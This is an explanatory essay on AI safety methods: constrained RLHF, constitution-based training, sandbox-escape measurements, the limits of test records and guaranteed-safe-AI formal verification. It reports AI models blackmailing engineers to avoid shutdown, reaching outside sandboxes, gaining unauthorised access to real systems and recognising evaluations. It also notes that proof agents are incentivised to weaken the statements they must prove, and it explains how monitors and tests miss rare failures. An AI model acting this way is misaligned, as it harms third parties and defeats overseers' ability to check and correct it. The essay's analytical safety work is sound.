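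*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one. A fixed penalty failed for the warehouse robot because it applied to all fall risk, but one that applies only to risk above the limit can work. If the robot earns 1 point per fast step and loses 3 points for each percentage point of fall probability above 5%, ten fast steps score 10 points, eleven about 9.9 and twelve about 9.5, so ten is best. The designer still has to choose a large enough penalty, because at 1 point per percentage point the robot would do best by always going fast.

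For models that process images as well as text, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) adjusts the logarithm of the penalty weight λ, so λ can shrink but never reach zero. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. With λ = 9, cost gets 90% of the weight and reward gets 10%, so a large penalty changes the balance without making each update larger.

### Training on written principles

A cost model reduces people's judgements to a number and leaves out their reasons. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which forms of this training carry over to new situations.

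In fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry had sometimes taken harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this behavior in Claude 4 mainly to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without software tools. That training had been enough when people used models mostly for chat, but it was not enough for agents.

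Some researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AI. As one piece of evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

To change these expectations, the team generated fictional stories in which AI systems behave well, along with documents about the constitution, and trained a model on both before its chat training. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

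Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they are first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. This makes sense because a set of examples fits many rules. For example, a transcript in which an AI declines to blackmail an engineer fits both "never threaten people" and "never mention an engineer's private life in an email".

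### What carried over

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training conversation by testing Claude Sonnet 4 on three dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
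| Near-copies of the dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

Training on transcripts of an AI turning down almost the same temptation as in the test had little effect until the responses also explained why, although this lesson should have been the easiest to apply. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about AI systems facing dilemmas of their own.

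The larger difference appeared in separate automated audits for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies.

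Small changes to the data also made a surprising difference. A model produced the advice by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no additional training. In another experiment, adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chats about harmful requests made the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster, even though the tools were useless for those requests. Apparently, what a model learns in plain chats stays partly tied to that format.

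These results are encouraging but cover only a few scenarios. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work. They do not expect the methods to stop a model from cheating if its training tasks reward cheating. They also found that models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own, which suggests that the training had not fully carried over to the models' own behaviour.

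Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of training data and measured the results to find data whose effects carried over. Several reasonable-looking variants failed, and the near-copies would have looked successful without the separate audits.

### The weakened sandbox

Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. The isolation is a written limit, and it sometimes has gaps. What an agent does when it finds a gap depends on its training.

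In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) test trained-in limits at Anthropic by giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehave outside the sandbox far less often than earlier models did.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Recent models therefore seem to look outside the sandbox much more often than they use what they find.

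The drop from 39% is large, but the gap between 3.3% and 3.1% means little, since reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model. A rate of 3.1% is still high for a limit that an agent meets repeatedly. If each opportunity to break the limit carried that risk independently, an agent would have about an even chance of using something forbidden at least once in 22 opportunities. Such opportunities should be much rarer in ordinary work than in a test that supplies one every time.

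Written measures can reduce the remaining risk. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe the sandbox and its rules to the model, give it a way to report holes, and check its actions before they run. With simple measures at deployment, models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often.

Mythos 5 had already caused harm outside a fictional scenario. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 10% to 36%, so the failure was frequent even allowing for the small number of runs.

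### What a clean test record proves

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose a model fails each task independently with probability p. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives this record a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were any higher, so good a record would occur less than 5% of the time. (The 3.7/N bound for the warehouse robot's slow steps is larger because it came from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% error at this end.)

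| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three hundred failures per million tasks may be acceptable if a failure is a rude reply, but clearly not if it is a deleted company database. One failure in 10,000 tests raises the bound to about 470 per million. Developers who fix that failure and rerun the same tests cannot claim the bound for zero failures, because they have fitted the model to the tests.

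Independent tests are also hard to create because developers often write them by varying a template. If 10,000 tests come from 100 templates and the model behaves the same way on every test from the same template, they count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 2.95%.

Tests must also resemble use, because the bound applies only to tasks from the same source as the tests. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve long sessions with unfamiliar tools, and no test does. The model could fail every one of those tasks, or 10,000 in a million, and still pass every test. Claude 4's safety training had a similar gap, and a test set made only of chats would have had it too. Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less representative, because the model then behaves best in the situations tested. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

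When people attack a model, its failure rate in tests no longer predicts its failure rate in use. A prompt that makes the model fail might turn up once in ten million ordinary tasks, but an attacker who finds it can send it as often as they like.

Companies therefore combine test results with judgement. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees, but describes the company's decisions about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold as ultimately "a function of vibes".

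### When the model suspects a test

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because its prompt can contain signs of a test and its response depends on the prompt. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In the worst case, tests in which the model considers that it might be being tested provide no evidence about how it behaves otherwise. Only 400 of 10,000 clean tests would then be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%, or up to 7,500 failures in a million tasks. Even those 400 might be unusual, for example because they were the simplest. The true loss of evidence is probably smaller, because the model may consider that possibility without acting on it, but nobody can determine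 the size of the loss from the test scores.

Pogorelec reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the drop from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox comparison could therefore reflect better recognition of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

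Mistaking a real situation for a test can be dangerous too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A trained-in limit against attacking real systems depends on the model being able to tell which systems are real. These cases are another example of the labelling problem, with the wrong label supplied by the people who set up the test.

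### Looking for failures in records

Developers can also search records of what models have done, which avoids having to invent realistic tests. Anthropic found the first three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts from security evaluations where it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed a group of transcripts in which the company later found the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

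The incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because the model had little opportunity to attack anyone in most of those transcripts. The first rate is more relevant for an agent about to receive internet access and a hacking task.

Failure rates from monitoring ordinary use also depend on the unit counted. Anthropic found some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one piece of model output. A long task can take 200 completions. If the unwanted actions were spread evenly, up to about 2% of such tasks could contain one, though far fewer would if the actions were clustered in a few sessions. The counts also include only the actions that the monitor recognised.

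## Could rules and models be written for open-ended settings?

Engineers could probably write rules and models for many bounded tasks in open-ended settings, but nobody knows how to write them for an agent that might do anything. The most ambitious proposal is "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a family of approaches with three parts. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

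This is shielding with a much larger model. The water-tank shield needed to model only the water level and the valve, while the world model here must include every future effect that matters to the specification.

### What each part must contain

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch the parts for several tasks, four of which are in the table.

| Task | World model | Safety specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
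| Translating a program from C to Rust | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do | The new program does the same as the old one and has no security flaws of the listed kinds |
| Driving a car | Road scenarios, including the car's parts, the weather and other people's behaviour | A ranked set of driving rules, plus a smaller core set for situations outside the scenarios |
| Screening DNA orders | How molecular structure relates to disease | Refuse sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins, and accept useful ones |
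| Diagnosing patients | The human body and outside causes of disease | Precise diagnoses and effective treatment advice |

Programmers can already write much of the first row formally. The last row is closer to a goal than a rule, because "effective treatment" has no definition that a program could check. For driving, how the rules are ranked matters as much as the rules themselves, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed.

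A much easier version of the DNA task is to build a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Its designers need a list and a way to match sequences against it, but no model of disease. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator, such as the learned world models in some shields, to models that experts have audited or that someone has proved consistent with physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. A strong guarantee needs a verifier that can at least calculate, after finite work, how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

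### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the main objections to their proposal themselves. One is that no model of biology, an economy or a society could ever be accurate enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least

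(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in 100,000. Establishing that by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 tests without an error, all of them similar to real use. Approving the system for short periods and then checking again keeps n small, which Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest.

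The proposed model of people lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, much like the water tank's abstraction. This works well when physics limits the possibilities. If a warehouse worker can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction and the robot takes half a second to stop, the worker can cover 1 metre before it stops, so the robot must keep at least that distance plus its own stopping distance. But nothing similar limits what a million investors might do after reading an AI system's market forecast. A set of behaviours wide enough to be correct would include a crash after almost any forecast, so the verifier would have to block nearly every forecast.

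Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but the model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit. They accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, particularly in models of people. The argument also doesn't cover accidental harm, which requires no accurate model.

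Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful because regulators and the public can then challenge them, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### Can anyone define harm?

Another objection is that "harm" has no agreed formal definition. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost anything. Designers can substitute something measurable, but an agent that optimises hard may satisfy the substitute and still do harm. For example, a rule that the warehouse robot must stay 1 metre away from people would let it park across a fire exit.

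Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can define harm for one task at a time and can apply to a whole system even when its parts have no formal definition of success. Nobody can define formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to write down. The proof still needs a limit on how often recognition fails. Another option is a rule that is stricter than necessary. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That avoids blaming the system for harm that would have happened anyway, though someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

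In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proofs in general but thinks that some software has no single notion of correctness to prove. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to its seat, whose quality depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. On this view, people should name the particular property they have proved instead of calling whole systems "verified". This is compatible with the replies above and suggests that guaranteed safe AI will produce many narrow guarantees before a broad one.

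### What if the facts are wrong?

A proof also can't correct a wrong measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. If a laboratory test classifies a poisonous compound as harmless, a verifier can still correctly prove that releasing it is safe according to the model.

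Their answer is to draw cautious conclusions from data, monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and have a trustworthy backup ready. They also describe sensors that would provably reveal tampering. These measures would catch forged data and some surprises, but they would not have caught the wet warehouse floor, which gave no visible sign that the model was wrong. The objection seems to hold in that case, and it applies equally to any learned method trained on the same wrong data.

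### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to test these ideas in its Safeguarded AI programme. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

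Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for writing and checking proofs. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership explained that many of the abilities it had planned to fund would probably arrive soon anyway.

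ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Its web page announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Power grids, transport and medical devices are possible later applications. In effect, ARIA has started where the objections are weakest, and its results will provide little evidence about biology or society for some time.

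### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proving software correct used to take a huge amount of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system core. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Ammann notes that the verified system withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

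Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude proved that no input of the permitted size could cause a crash. Testing could not have covered every input, because the number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

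EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do.
- They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that its output is correct.
- They apply to programs that run a single thread, have a fixed amount of memory and contain all their library code, on a RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux.

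Claude also patched bugs, so some proofs apply only to the repaired code. Most people run these libraries on other processors, x86 or ARM, and load shared code while the program runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes how much harder x86 is. One text-comparison routine has 14 instructions in the RISC-V setup and 316 in the x86 version. Leip's team proved that every run of one x86 program that gets past its start-up code ends in a specified way, assuming a particular processor and no outside interference, but the theorem doesn't rule out a crash during start-up.

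The comparison with seL4 therefore exaggerates how much less work proofs now take. The seL4 proof established that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. The comparison also sets calendar time ("a few weeks") against labour (person-years). Other results do go beyond crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Proofs clearly take much less work than they used to, though nobody can yet say by what factor.

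### Why software is the favourable case

Code is easier to model than open-ended settings mainly because its meaning is already formal. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, so engineers can write one model of the processor and reuse it for every program. They can also test that model easily by running the same code on a real chip and comparing the results. No manual defines what a shopper or a virus will do next, and a model of one warehouse floor may be wrong for another.

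Claude also needed almost no new specifications for the 123 libraries, because "does not crash" means the same thing for every program and the fuzz tests already contained the other checks.

Checking is easy to automate too. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. Nobody has to read the proofs, which would be impractical for the 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their proofs at about 180 million lines, and Keles puts them at a billion.

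The tools around the checker can still fail. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows that the proof language Lean marked a short, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug was in a function that splits text, not in the kernel, the small core that checks proofs. Lean's developers have fixed it.

### Cheap proofs of the wrong statement

A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem says what was intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of programs that translate mathematics into formal statements. The input was the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One program translated it with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and any conclusion follows from it, including 3ˣ⁺²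 = 51.

A safety rule can fail in the same way. Suppose an AI system writes the rule "if the distance to the stairwell is below zero, stop" for the warehouse robot. Distances are never negative, so every policy obeys the rule, including one that drives the robot over the edge. A proof that the robot obeys the rule would be short and valid, but it wouldn't show that the robot is safe.

The model of the system can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model a widely used program that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original research paper. That model passed every check but reflected little of the program's code. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to examine most carefully.

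### Models that write rules for other models

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. A person may find it hard to judge a page of formulas but easy to decide whether a robot should stop in a particular situation.

The danger is that one AI model may write the world model, the rule and the proof without anyone reviewing the first two. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. The statement should therefore be independently checked and settled before the search for a proof begins. Chaudhuri and colleagues do this by having a person guide the agent that writes the specifications. Separate agents write the proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

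The specification needs its own tests. A reviewer can ask for one realistic case that satisfies its assumptions, which would have exposed both the whole-number mistake and the negative distance. Another test is to break the program deliberately and check whether the proof still passes, as Fonseca and colleagues did with a verified server program. The world model needs to be compared with the real system on data that its author did not choose.

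Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-written rules are wrong and a reviewing model misses a quarter of the errors, which is the rate Tolmach and Klaus report from one study of language models judging specifications. One reviewer would leave 25 wrong rules. A second reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would leave about six, but a second copy of the same model might leave all 25. If the reviewing model is also untrustworthy, it might approve a harmful exception on purpose. Ammann lists as an open question how far such tools depend on the AI's reliability and alignment.

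People can still read the most important parts if they are short enough. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. At 200 lines an hour, reading those 26,000 lines carefully once would take about 130 hours, which is reasonable for an app that millions of people use. Outsiders also need evidence that a proof applies to the system they have. For software, they can check that their copy matches the verified one bit for bit. A warehouse operator would have to measure the floor to check that it matches the proof's assumptions, and repeat the measurement after the floor is mopped.
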